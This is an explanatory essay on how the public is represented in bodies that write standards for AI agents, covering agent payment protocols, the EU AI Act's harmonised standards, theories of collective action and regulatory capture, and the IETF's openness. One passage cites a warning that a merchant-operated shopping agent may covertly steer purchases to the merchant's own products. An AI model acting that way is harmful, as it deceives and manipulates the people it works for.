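# Representing the public in AI standards and agent governance bodies

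## What are AI standards and agent governance bodies, and what do they decide for users?

AI standards are published technical rules for building, testing and managing AI systems. A growing number of them cover AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for someone, such as buying, booking or sending data. An agent that books a flight, for example, has to identify itself to the airline, show that a customer sent it and arrange payment. Private organisations write most of the rules for these steps. *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, describes standards bodies as reliant on employees of large technology companies. Civil society (consumer groups, trade unions, rights groups and other non-profits independent of vendors and governments) takes very little part.

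A standard is an agreed way of making, testing or managing something. For example, manufacturers across a country build electric plugs to one pattern, so one company's appliance fits another's socket. A protocol is a standard that sets which messages systems send each other, in what order, and what each side has to check. A standards body writes standards for others to adopt, by choice or because a law refers to them. A trust body, such as a certifier or a registry, decides which products, keys or agents others should trust. One organisation can do both jobs.

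Shoppers have a diffuse interest in the wording of a payment protocol, because there are many of them and each has little to gain or lose. A company whose agent has to pass the protocol's checks has a concentrated interest, because the wording may determine whether its product works at all. This imbalance is why critics worry about capture, which means steering a rule-making body towards the interests of those it makes rules for, at the expense of the public it should serve. A committee full of vendors is not proof of capture, since vendors know how the products work, have to build whatever the committee agrees, and lose customers when agents misbehave.

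### One decision: what a shopping agent shows before it pays

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification that began at Google, sets out two ways for a user to authorize an agent's purchase of, for example, running shoes. With the "human present", the user sees the final basket and approves both it and the payment. With the "human not present", the user approves limits in advance, and the agent later assembles a basket within them and signs for it with its own cryptographic key. In both cases the seller receives a signed record, which AP2 calls a mandate, and must check it with deterministic code. No language model may run the screen on which the user gives consent, presumably because the specification treats the agent itself as a potential attacker.

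That last rule is good for users, and vendors wrote it. Other choices in the specification serve users less well. It recommends, but does not require, that an advance permission expire as soon as the task allows. One company may fill several or all of the protocol's five roles, so the firm that supplies the agent may also run the consent screen. The specification does not cover how disputes are handled or how an agent works out what its user wants. A shopper could therefore have excellent proof of having approved a purchase but no rule on whether the agent compared the shops fairly. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that an agent operated by a merchant has a reason to steer purchases towards the merchant's own products, and that the customer may not be able to tell.

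Limits that run over time are harder still. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, from a payments news site, describes an agent with permission to spend $300 a month on groceries. A first purchase of $70 is fine, and the next two may be too. A fourth could break the limit even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong, so somebody has to keep a running total. EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind chip card specifications, has proposed a shared layer in which payment companies would register and look up what a consumer has authorised. Shoppers have a stake in who may read that register and whether the totals are correct.

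Four sorts of authority could settle what the user sees.

Legislatures can set rules for online purchases. Under Directive 2011/83/EU (2011), the EU's main law on consumer contracts, an online trader must make the buyer aware of the main features of the goods, the total price and the length of any commitment, clearly and directly before the order. The buyer must also explicitly acknowledge the duty to pay. Whether an agent can do this for its user remains unresolved, according to CERRE, so the legal status of the "human not present" mode in Europe is unsettled. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use breaks the law. That covers the shop's agent but leaves open what happens when the shopper's own agent makes the mistake.

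A standards body could also settle it. EMVCo published its draft in September 2026. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry association behind the passkeys that are replacing passwords, announced in April that it would develop rules for payments by agents, starting from AP2 and a Mastercard framework. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing them.

A protocol's maintainers have the authority to change its text and code. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a commerce protocol designed to work with AP2, requires sellers to refuse any order that arrives without the right mandate and platforms to verify the seller's signature before showing the user the checkout. By changing a few lines like these in a new version, maintainers can change what every shopper on the system sees.

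A trust body could decide in practice which protections users get by choosing what to test. The FIDO Alliance both writes specifications and certifies products. Visa and Mastercard are working with the payments company Ant International on a "know your agent" framework, named after the "know your customer" checks that banks run (PYMNTS, *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework*, 2026). A certifier might refuse to certify agents that hide delivery charges until late in a purchase, or it might check only that the cryptography works.

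Of these four, only the legislature answers to people shoppers elect. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) reports European research on consumers' views. They seemed comfortable taking advice from AI, but most were not ready to let an agent control their money.

### Four kinds of body

The organisations that write these rules differ in whom they admit and how they decide. Several decide by consensus rather than by majority vote or unanimity. Consensus means agreement without sustained, unresolved objections, as judged by a chair.

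| Kind of body | Who may join | What it costs | Who decides, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| National delegations: ISO and IEC worldwide, CEN and CENELEC in Europe | One member per country; individuals and companies enter through that country's mirror committee | Varies by country; some national bodies charge for a committee seat | Experts draft by consensus, then countries vote: one vote each at ISO and IEC, weighted votes at CEN and CENELEC |
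| Open to any individual: the IETF, which writes core internet protocols | Anyone | Nothing on the mailing lists; a registration fee for meetings | "Rough consensus" as judged by the chairs of a working group, then approval by a steering group |
| Paid-membership consortia: the W3C for the web, Linux Foundation projects for open-source software | Mainly organisations that sign up as members; the W3C also admits invited experts without a fee | An annual fee that depends on the member's size or tier | At the W3C, consensus with a formal procedure for objections; in many Linux Foundation projects, a board for money and a technical committee for the code |
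| Stakeholder body: ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names | Anyone who fits one of its groups | No fee; members find their own time and travel | The groups develop policy and a board of 20 takes the final decision; a committee for individual users advises |

A mirror committee is the national committee that settles a country's position and vote on a European or international standard. Mirror committees make the first kind of body look more governmental than it is. CEPS's *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023), a commentary from another Brussels think tank, notes that CEN and CENELEC are private non-profits with 34 member countries, and that the national bodies consist mostly of companies. A national delegation may therefore consist largely of industry representatives.

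The bodies now writing rules for agents mostly resemble the third row. The FIDO Alliance calls itself a "member-driven forum". EMVCo circulated its draft to its Associates, a class of industry participants, and then gave everyone else about a month, until 30 September, to comment. By then, the Associates had already reviewed the draft's structure. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a Linux Foundation project that hosts several of the protocols agents use, has a governing board and a technical committee.

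The cost column understates what organisations spend to take part. *How to engage with internet standardisation and governance bodies?* (Iwanska, 2025), a guide for non-profits, notes that ICANN charges nothing to join but that an organisation still needs money for staff time and travel. ICANN offers fellowships to some newcomers. A company can treat these expenses as part of product development, while a consumer group has to find a donor. Whether open participation, reserved seats or the Agentic AI Foundation's paid tiers give users any influence depends on who takes part and what they can do there.

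### How a voluntary rule comes to bind people

Standards are voluntary when a committee publishes them. They gain force in other ways, most formally when a law refers to them.

The EU's AI Act is the leading example. It sets broad "essential requirements" for high-risk systems, which are those that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A biometric identification system, for instance, must have an "appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act doesn't specify what counts as appropriate, including how many false matches are too many. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards that fill in the detail, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard. Regulators then presume that a product that follows the standard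 meets the requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

The company can still prove compliance another way, and a regulator can still show that a product that follows the standard breaks the law. But the presumption changes the incentives considerably, because following the cited text is cheap and predictable, while any other route means persuading an authority from scratch. CEN-CENELEC says JTC 21's standards could offer manufacturers this presumption in future.

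On 19 October 2026, the European Commission announced the citation of EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for quality management in high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers how a provider organises and documents its work, and sets no threshold for accuracy. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, puts the Act's full effect in 2028, after amendments in 2026.

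Defenders of this arrangement argue that it divides the work sensibly, with EU institutions making the political and legal decisions and engineers working out the technical means. Parliament could hardly vote on test methods for every product, and would be slow to revise them. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that this division holds for AI, because deciding how much error is acceptable in a system that affects fundamental rights is a political choice. The institute wrote before the Act became law and interviewed only a few experts, but its reasoning depends mainly on the wording of the requirements. It adds that if no standard exists, each company makes the choice alone, which is hardly better for the public. Its proposed remedies include common specifications, which are rules the Commission would write itself.

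The legal route at least goes through a public institution, the European Commission, which people can lobby, sue or complain about. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, pressed the Commission to be more open about how these standards are written.

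Market adoption has no such gate. A shop that wants orders from a popular agent has to support whatever protocol that agent uses, and the protocol's requirements then bind the shop as firmly as many laws do. This pressure can build quickly. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, Birch (2026) relays Meta's statements that 10 million people in the US downloaded its Muse agent in 40 days, that shopping was the most common use, and that purchases averaged more than $200.

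Shared protocols also benefit users, and vendors make a strong case for them on this point. The FIDO Alliance argues that without a common way to prove who authorised an agent and within what limits, people may have to hand over their passwords, and shops cannot tell a legitimate agent from an impostor.

No single protocol has won yet. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a winner because there probably will not be one. Days later, PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reported that a group including Meta, Sierra, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart was developing another open standard. This competition might discourage bad protocols, since merchants and agent makers can switch to others. But few people will choose an agent for its payment protocol, so shoppers benefit only to the extent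 that those companies want what shoppers want.

The remaining route is procurement, in which a government department or large company writes a standard into its tenders and suppliers who want the contract comply. EU law lets public buyers do this if they accept equivalent solutions. In the United States, federal agencies that protect sensitive data with encryption must use modules validated against FIPS 140, a government standard, and vendors that want federal customers build to it. The buyer's needs shape the rule, and other customers often get the same product.

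### Who counts as a user

AP2's glossary defines the user as "the human initiating the task and providing financial authority". This is sensible for a payment protocol, which has to identify whose money is at stake, but it leaves out the partner who shares the bank account and the person whose address the agent passes to a courier.

The people most affected by some AI systems are not their users. An employer may use software to rank job applicants, who never use it themselves, and a police force may use face recognition on a crowd. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act used the word "user" for the organisation operating a system, which in the face recognition example meant the police, not the people in the crowd. The final Act calls that organisation the "deployer". In this wider discussion, "user" also includes the people on whom others use a system.

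Most people in both groups will never hear of the committee that wrote the rules. Neither will most people who have no direct contact with the system, such as a bank customer who has never tried a shopping agent but whose bank might spread its losses from agent fraud across every account. A consumer association can ask its members what shoppers think. The people in the crowd have no association, and many do not know that a camera picked them out, so anyone who claims to speak for them in a working group has to do it without instructions from them.

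## Why do a few vendors organise better than millions of users?

Shoppers have associations and outnumber the vendors of shopping agents by millions to one, yet when a committee writes the rules, they are hardly better represented than the people in the crowd. The usual explanation comes from *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the American economist Mancur Olson.

### Olson's argument

Olson starts with a benefit that nobody can withhold from the people it covers. A rule that protects shoppers, for example, protects both those who paid to campaign for it and those who didn't. Everyone in the group wants the benefit but would rather somebody else paid for it. This is as true of five firms as of five million people, so a common interest alone doesn't explain who organises. That also depends on how much of the benefit each member gets.

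Olson writes Vg for the gain to the whole group and Fi for the fraction of it that goes to one member, i. That member's own gain is therefore Vi = Fi × Vg. Obtaining the benefit costs C. Somebody who has to pay all of C comes out ahead only if Vi is greater than C, and dividing both sides by Vg gives the condition:

Fi > C/Vg

A member of a group will pay for a shared benefit if their share of the gain is worth more than the whole cost. Suppose landowners want a property tax rebate worth $1 million in total, and one of them owns a tenth of the land. That owner gains $100,000, so they will hire a $50,000 lobbyist alone, and the others get the rebate free.

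Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member meets the condition. In an "intermediate" group nobody does, but the group is small enough for members to notice who is contributing, and they may strike a bargain. A "latent" group is so large that no single contribution makes a visible difference, so no member has a reason to contribute. Large groups also have to spend more on finding members, agreeing who pays what and staffing an office, and most of this spending comes before any benefit.

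In this invented example, a committee is considering a weak rule on what an agent must show its user before paying. The rule would cost each of 100 million users $2 a year and earn each of five vendors $20 million a year. Taking part in the committee costs $500,000, and whoever takes part unopposed gets the rule they want.

| | One user | One vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Stake of the whole group (Vg) | $200 million | $100 million |
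| Own fraction of it (Fi) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5 |
| Cost as a fraction of the group's stake (C/Vg) | 1 in 400 | 1 in 200 |
| Own stake (Vi) | $2 | $20 million |
| Worth paying $500,000? | No | Yes |

Suppose every vendor sends a representative to a standards committee, no user does, and the committee adopts a rule that costs the public $200 million to give vendors $100 million. Half a cent from each of 100 million users would have paid for a seat to represent them. But no single user's contribution determines whether the seat is funded, and someone would have to collect all 100 million contributions.

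The assumption that attending decides the rule is unrealistic, but relaxing it changes little. A vendor recovers its costs in the first year if attending raises the chance of the weak rule by 2.5 percentage points. For a single user, attending would not be worthwhile however much it changed the odds.

In the example, the rule benefits all five vendors, so four could stay away and let the largest do the work. Olson expected small groups to behave somewhat like this. In practice, rival vendors often all attend, presumably because each has details of its own product to protect as well as the shared interest.

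Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson argues that they manage it by selling their members something other than political representation. The American Medical Association offered doctors help with malpractice suits and a journal that 89% of doctors in one Michigan survey received, and its political power was a by-product. A consumer association that sells product tests and uses the proceeds to campaign works the same way. But its subscribers pay for advice on washing machines, so its work on a technical committee on payment mandates has to compete for whatever money is left over.

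Olson thought particular industries were powerful because each had few firms. Of 421 trade associations in American metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. But he saw business as a whole as another latent group, and thought its national federations had no more power than the big unions or farm groups. The thousands of small shops that must support whichever protocol the popular agents use are therefore in a position much closer to the shoppers' than to that of the firms writing the protocol.

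### Why industries obtain rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler applied this reasoning to government. He argued that an industry as a rule obtains regulation for itself, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can ask the state for cash, barriers against new rivals, curbs on competing products or help in fixing prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer the barriers, because newcomers would soon share any cash. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well.

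In his account, consumers put up with this because each of them would lose more by finding out about a quota and opposing it than they lose to the quota itself. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, and the mild gratitude of everyone else is not enough to keep that legislator in office.

Standards bodies have no subsidies to hand out, but a standard can still keep rivals away, and even a good rule may do so. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports a point by Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, that American drug safety and effectiveness requirements are expensive to meet and that large established firms bear the cost far better than small innovators. The new European standard on quality management for high-risk AI probably works similarly, since a company with a compliance department can spread the paperwork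 over many products.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. He studied the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where railways had less to fear because they mostly carried goods over long distances. Together with road quality, these factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also tried to explain when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, but more than half of his coefficients were not statistically significant. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), published in ProMarket by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, calls the evidence that private interests distort politics overwhelming, but adds that regulation is worse than the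 problem it addresses only in some cases.

### Placing AI standards in Wilson's table

According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture theory was misguided and sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test it. His 1980 book of the same name sorts proposals by whether few or many people would bear the costs, and whether few or many would enjoy the benefits. The category names and general examples below follow a Stanford GSB course slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001). The last column applies the scheme to AI agents.

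| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name | General example | A comparable decision on AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Interest-group politics | Telecommunications | Whether banks, shops or agent makers may read a register of what consumers have authorised |
| Many | Few | Client politics | Rivers and harbours projects | Letting an agent's spending permission run for as long as the vendor likes |
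| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing a tax loophole | Making vendors disclose the commissions their agents earn |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Higher welfare payments | A common way for agents to identify themselves to websites |

Olson and Stigler mostly describe client politics, and much protocol drafting fits that description because each loosely worded clause costs any one shopper so little. Proposals that would impose a visible cost on vendors for everyone else's benefit are the hardest to pass. Wilson called their politics "entrepreneurial" because they need someone, perhaps an official or a campaigner, who can make a small loss to millions feel like a public wrong.

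The table sorts changes in policy, as *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) explains, so one issue can move from row to row. If agents overspend under loose permissions and card issuers have to refund the customers, the cost then falls on a few large banks, which will send people to the next meeting. The scheme is better for sorting cases than for predicting results. Its evidence came from nine authors writing on nine regulatory programmes, which Wilson had not chosen by any particular method, according to *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's review of the book.

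### What standards work costs

A campaigner can make a case to a legislator in an afternoon, but a technical committee may work on one text for years. Under consensus, an objection counts only if someone keeps pressing it, so a volunteer who makes a good point in March and misses the June meeting may find that the group has closed the issue.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing draft standards. Committees in the ISO and CEN systems circulate working drafts among their members and invite public comment late, after the structure is settled. EMVCo handled its agent payments draft in much the same way. Consumer groups can hardly consult their members on drafts they aren't allowed to share.

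Expertise also costs users more than it costs vendors. "Shoppers should not pay by accident" is a reasonable demand, but a committee can adopt it only as a clause, preferably with a test that shows whether a product meets it. Writing such a clause for an agent protocol takes some knowledge of both cryptography and consumer law. Vendors already employ people with this knowledge and pay only for the time they spend on the committee. A non-profit may have to hire someone, so C in Olson's formula is larger for the side with less to spend. Paying advocates would reduce this cost directly.

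Someone also has to prepare a first draft before the committee meets, and that is often a company with a specification or an internal policy already written. AP2 and the Mastercard framework serve as such drafts at the FIDO Alliance. A company whose own policy becomes the standard complies from the first day, while its rivals have to rebuild their products. Its assumptions also stay in the text unless someone argues for removing them, clause by clause. Vendors can fairly reply that a draft already used in real products is more likely to work, and that a committee starting from a blank page may finish after the market has settled on something else.

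### Where diffuse interests win

Olson overstated his case when he concluded that very large groups would normally get nothing unless someone compelled their members to contribute or offered them a separate reward. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), point out that his reasoning holds when the cost of a benefit rises with the number of people who enjoy it. The cost of lobbying mostly does not rise this way. Winning a tax loophole, for example, may take the same effort whether it helps one company or a thousand.

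When the cost is fixed, a larger group is more likely to contain someone keen and rich enough to pay it. If one person in a hundred would cover the whole cost, as Oliver and Marwell suppose, the chance of having at least one such person is about 10% in a group of 10, about 60% in a group of 100, and nearly 100% in a group of 1,000. In the invented example, if all 100 million users lose exactly $2, nobody pays, however many users there are. But if one in ten million cared enough to put up $500,000, there would be about ten such people, and the chance of finding none would be around 1 in 22,000.

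This correction shifts the problem from the number of users to what participation requires. Oliver and Marwell allow that group size is irrelevant when a good requires more than anyone is willing to contribute, a case they call extreme but common. Olson had partly anticipated them. In a footnote, he accepted that one enthusiast might supply millions of people with a benefit that takes little to provide, but thought the amount would be a tiny fraction of what the group would want. For standards, that could mean a single advocate, who must first know that the committee exists, trying to follow a dozen working groups.

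The economists Esteban and Ray (2001) also show mathematically that larger groups can be more effective if the burden on each person rises steeply enough as they do more, because a large group can divide the work into small shares. This applies well to petitions and letters to legislators but poorly to committee work, where a thousand people who each give an hour will mostly spend it learning the vocabulary.

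Gunnar Trumbull of Harvard Business School doubts that organisation is the main obstacle. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), he argues that weak interests win when they persuade legislators that their aims are more legitimate than industry's. They do this by forming "legitimacy coalitions" with regulators and some firms, around a story about the public good such as protection from harm or wider access to a product. His cases include farm policy in Europe and drug policy in the United States, where he finds industry less powerful than people commonly think. Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) reports that the book led Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution to consider seriously whether history had weakened Olson's analysis.

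In Trumbull's cases, however, the coalition had to persuade people who held public office. The maintainers of a payment protocol aren't elected, and a claim to speak for the public probably matters less to them. Europe's harmonised standards are closer to Trumbull's cases, because the European Commission must decide whether to cite each one and must answer for that decision.

Users often do best when some company wants the same thing for its own reasons. Stigler found examples even though he argued that industries usually shape regulation for their own benefit. Farmers with their own trucks helped to defeat the truck weight limits that railways wanted, and states with many livestock farmers were slower to license vets, whose fees those farmers paid. In agent payments, card issuers that refund fraud want clear proof of what a customer approved, and shops want agents that don't steer buyers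 to a rival. But these companies stop helping when their interests no longer match those of users. A shop that objects to a biased agent may still be happy to reveal a delivery charge late in its own checkout.

### What would count as capture

All this shows how a few vendors could bend a standard. Whether they have done so in a given case is a matter of evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers of regulation skip this step. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, of Harvard Business School, narrow the usual meaning of capture: the industry must turn regulation its way consistently or repeatedly, through its own "intent and action". Anyone alleging capture should then be able to show three things, restated here for standards:

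1. **A benchmark.** The critic says what the public interest required, clearly enough that others could prove the critic wrong.
2. **A shift.** The text moved away from that benchmark and towards what vendors wanted, ideally between one draft and the next.
3. **Action and intent.** Vendors knowingly pushed for the change, and their push plausibly caused a good part of it.

Much of what people offer as proof doesn't meet the definition. It isn't enough to show that vendors profit from a rule, because the same rule can also serve the public. It isn't enough to show a motive either. Historians have long quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, assured a railway president that the new federal railway commission would adopt the railways' views. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter records only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected.

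Even textbook cases of industry influence can turn out to be wrong. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted no competition. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (2014), the concluding chapter of the same book, report that a closer look at the record revealed no sign of improper pressure and that every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. They also warn that regulators of complicated industries have to get information from firms, so their decisions may seem to favour industry even when officials are doing their best for the public.

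The benchmark is the most contestable part of the test when it is applied to AI standards. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests basing it on what the legislature enacted. That works for Europe's harmonised standards, because the AI Act and the Commission's request set out what they are for. A private payment protocol has no statute behind it, so a critic would have to use consumer law or the body's own stated aims. If a consortium promises only to serve its members, its members can hardly capture it, although the public may have good reason to object once everyone has to use its rules.

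Capture can also keep requirements out of a standard. Carpenter and Moss call capture "corrosive" when firms weaken or prevent rules, and they think this is now more common than the barriers to entry that worried Stigler. In a standard, the evidence would be a proposed requirement that disappeared after vendors objected. They also discuss "cultural" capture, in which regulators absorb an industry's outlook without noticing. This could easily happen in a committee where most members have worked for vendors, but Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if firms set out to produce it.

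AP2 recommends, but does not require, that advance permissions expire as soon as the task allows, which makes it a useful test case for claims of capture. The clause alone shows only that the rule is loose, and there may be an ordinary reason for that, such as repeat grocery orders. A case for capture would need something like an earlier draft with a firm limit and a vendor's request to soften it, with the vendor's convenience as the stated reason. If the limit had been removed and nobody could trace why, "vendor advantage" would be a fairer description. A pattern across several clauses would be more persuasive than one.

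The right remedy depends on the degree of capture. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each year a protocol saves the public $900 million in fraud and costs $300 million to run. If vendors' influence on the drafting costs the public another $200 million, the protocol is still worth $400 million a year, and it makes sense to repair it. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. They suspect it is far more common than strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no rules or entirely new ones.

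Carpenter and Moss admit that their test for capture is strict enough to miss some real cases. Even American airline regulation before the 1980s, which they consider the nearest thing to a proven example, lacks firm evidence of intent. Users can lose without capture if vendors write what suits their products and nobody there represents shoppers, and better representation might help in that case too. The test also depends heavily on which records a body keeps and publishes. On an open mailing list, anyone can look up who asked for a change and what they said about it. A closed committee may publish only the final text, so a lack of evidence against its members means little.

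## Does a body open to everyone represent users? The IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols that carry web pages, email and video calls, is one of the most open standards bodies. It has no members and charges nothing to join. Anyone can read decades of its drafts, mailing lists and minutes without an account. Its newer work on protocols for AI agents follows the same rules. The IETF is therefore a good test of whether free entry and a public record are enough to give users a say.

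### How the IETF decides

The IETF does its work in working groups, of which it had 138 at the end of 2025. Each has a charter, one or more chairs and a public mailing list. Anyone may submit a proposal, called an Internet-Draft. If a group adopts it, participants revise the text, often for years, until the chairs judge that the group has "rough consensus". The whole IETF can then comment before a steering group decides whether to publish the text as an RFC ("request for comments"), the IETF's term for a finished document. Companies can choose whether to adopt an RFC.

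Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014) says chairs should ask whether the group has dealt with each objection, however many people hold it. A hundred supporters don't make a consensus if five people have raised a serious technical problem that nobody has answered, and five supporters may be enough if the group has properly answered everything the other hundred said. A company therefore can't win just by sending a hundred employees, and one well-prepared consumer advocate can hold up a bad clause. But somebody has to raise the objection, because chairs don't have to work out what absent consumers would have said.

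Everyone in the IETF speaks as an individual. In Digital Watch's *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy* (2025), the IETF's chair, Roman Danyliw, said that governments and companies get no special treatment. He also said that a decision taken in a meeting isn't final until people on the mailing list have had time to object, usually one to three weeks. Remote participants can get their fees for the big meetings waived. Almost 40% of documents had at least one author who had not attended a meeting in person in recent memory.

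Individuals still need somebody to pay for their time, usually an employer. Knodel, Salazar and Ansari (2023) say in *A Guide to the Internet Engineering Task Force for Public Interest Advocates* that companies make this investment to get a specification that suits their patents and technology. Companies often arrive with a finished design, as Google did with QUIC, a protocol that speeds up web connections. In the IETF's 2025 community survey, the statement that people contribute as individuals and not for their employers scored 3.39 out of 5, the lowest of any statement about working groups for the fourth year running (IETF, 2026). Respondents gave 4.10 to the statement that groups deliver choices based on rough consensus, so most of them seem to think the procedure works despite employers' influence.

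Participation also takes a lot of time. Regular participants reported a median of six hours a week in the 2025 survey and nine in 2024. The IETF (2025) found that people took 15 to 20 years to feel they understood its processes well, so a non-profit that funds one person for a single year covers only a small part of that time.

The IETF does limit employers' influence over who leads it. A nominating committee chooses the chair, the steering group and most of the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the overall design of the internet's protocols. The committee's ten voting members are drawn at random from volunteers, and under RFC 8713 (2020) no more than two may have the same primary affiliation. To qualify, volunteers must have attended meetings regularly, held a post in a working group or written RFCs, which rules out most people who might speak for users. But a company may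 send as many engineers as it likes to the working groups.

### Who takes part

In the same 2025 survey, 53.3% of respondents identified with business, 22.2% with academia, 9.2% with civil society and 8.3% with government. These are the figures people are most likely to quote, but they describe only those who answered. The IETF sent the survey to about 50,000 mailing-list addresses and reports 1,480 responses in one place and more than 1,700 in another, so about 3% replied. The civil-society share is therefore roughly 140 to 160 people, who chose to answer and picked their own category.

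The survey gives someone who silently follows one list the same weight as an engineer with twenty RFCs, so its figures don't count authors or measure influence. In 2025, 4,457 people posted to the lists and 3,112 wrote drafts. In its report on the 2024 survey, the IETF acknowledged that respondents select themselves. Comparisons between years also need care, because the IETF's executive director, Daley (2025), announced that the charts on sector and employment in the 2023 and 2024 reports were wrong and had been replaced.

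Studies of the archives avoid the self-selection problem. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, combined 2.4 million emails with all 8,711 RFCs published up to the end of 2020. They identified employers for about 80% of authors on RFCs since 2001. The ten most common employers supplied 25.6% of authors in 2001 and 35.4% in 2020, and Cisco alone supplied about 12%. Academics rose from 8.1% to 13.6%. Africa and South America each supplied about 0.5%. The researchers identified academics and consultants by words such as "University" in an employer's name, but had no category for civil society, so any advocates are counted as "other".

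*Two Decades of IETF Affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period and includes everyone who took part, not only authors. It traced 73,764 participants and 6,940 organisations from 2001 to 2023. The number of organisations held steady, the number of individuals fell, and the concentration of activity in the most active organisations was "(very) roughly stable". The researchers knew the affiliation of only 40.8% of participants, and the rest probably aren't a random sample, since someone who posts twice from a personal email address leaves fewer records than a company engineer who registers for every meeting. The two results are compatible, because a few employers can supply more of the authors while activity among all participants stays about as concentrated as before.

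Fewer people have much influence at the IETF than attend it. *An Empirical Analysis of the Internet Engineering Task Force with Computational Methods* (Perkins, 2024) reports that the best-connected tenth of participants send 60% of the emails, and a few organisations employ a growing share of the most prolific authors. It lists the effect of non-commercial participants as a subject for future work. *Analyzing IETF Data* (Doty, 2021) names consumer advocates and civil rights organisations among the voices that are rare or missing. The data can therefore show that companies supply most of the labour and that advocates are scarce, but not how much the few advocates achieve.

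Commercial stakes also seem to slow agreement. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied the IETF from 1993 to 2003, when the internet turned from a research network into a business. In his model, everyone wants a standard, but firms profit from different versions of it, so each has a reason to hold out and hope the others give way. He measured the share of each working group's email that came from commercial participants. He then compared standards-track documents, which tell companies what to build, with informational documents, which give firms less to fight over. As commercial participation rose, the standards took longer relative to the informational documents.

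Simcoe measured delay, so his results don't show whether users got worse standards. But a slow process is hardest on people who aren't paid to take part. McQuistin and colleagues found that the median time from first draft to RFC rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. They found no strong correlation between this increase and the growing complexity of the documents.

### Rules that stand in for absent users

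The IETF knows that most users don't take part in its work. In RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users* (Nottingham, 2020), the IAB argues that IETF decisions should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. The document acknowledges that the IETF community has no special insight into what is good for users, so it asks working groups to consult the people their decisions affect, and to consider harm to users even when a proposal would satisfy every participant.

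Three years earlier, Niels ten Oever and Corinne Cath published RFC 8280, *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (2017). It connects design choices to rights such as privacy and free expression, and includes questions for reviewers, such as whether a protocol reveals who is talking to whom or makes it easier to block particular content. RFC 9620 (2024) updated the questions.

Both documents have less authority than they seem to. RFC 8890 is an informational document from the IAB, so it states the board's view, not a rule the IETF community agreed to follow. RFC 8280 came from the Internet Research Task Force, a sister organisation that doesn't write standards. Every RFC must discuss security, but discussing human rights is optional, and a working group may ignore a human-rights review if it can answer the technical objections. Advocates can still cite both documents instead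 of arguing from scratch that users matter. Knodel and colleagues conclude that guidance can't change the IETF's habits unless people who represent users are there to apply it.

### Banks, browsers and TLS 1.3

The TLS protocol encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. In a common older mode, one long-lived private key on the server could unlock every session. Banks and other large organisations relied on this to monitor traffic inside their data centres, giving copies of the key to equipment that looked for fraud, malware and faults. But anyone who recorded the traffic and later stole the key could read everything. TLS 1.3 removed this mode and made the two sides agree on a fresh key for each session.

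In September 2016, when the design was nearly finished, a technology group for American financial firms wrote to the working group's mailing list that the change would stop its members from monitoring their own networks, which regulators expected them to do. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson replied that the request came very late and that the answer was no, because the group was trying to build a more secure internet.

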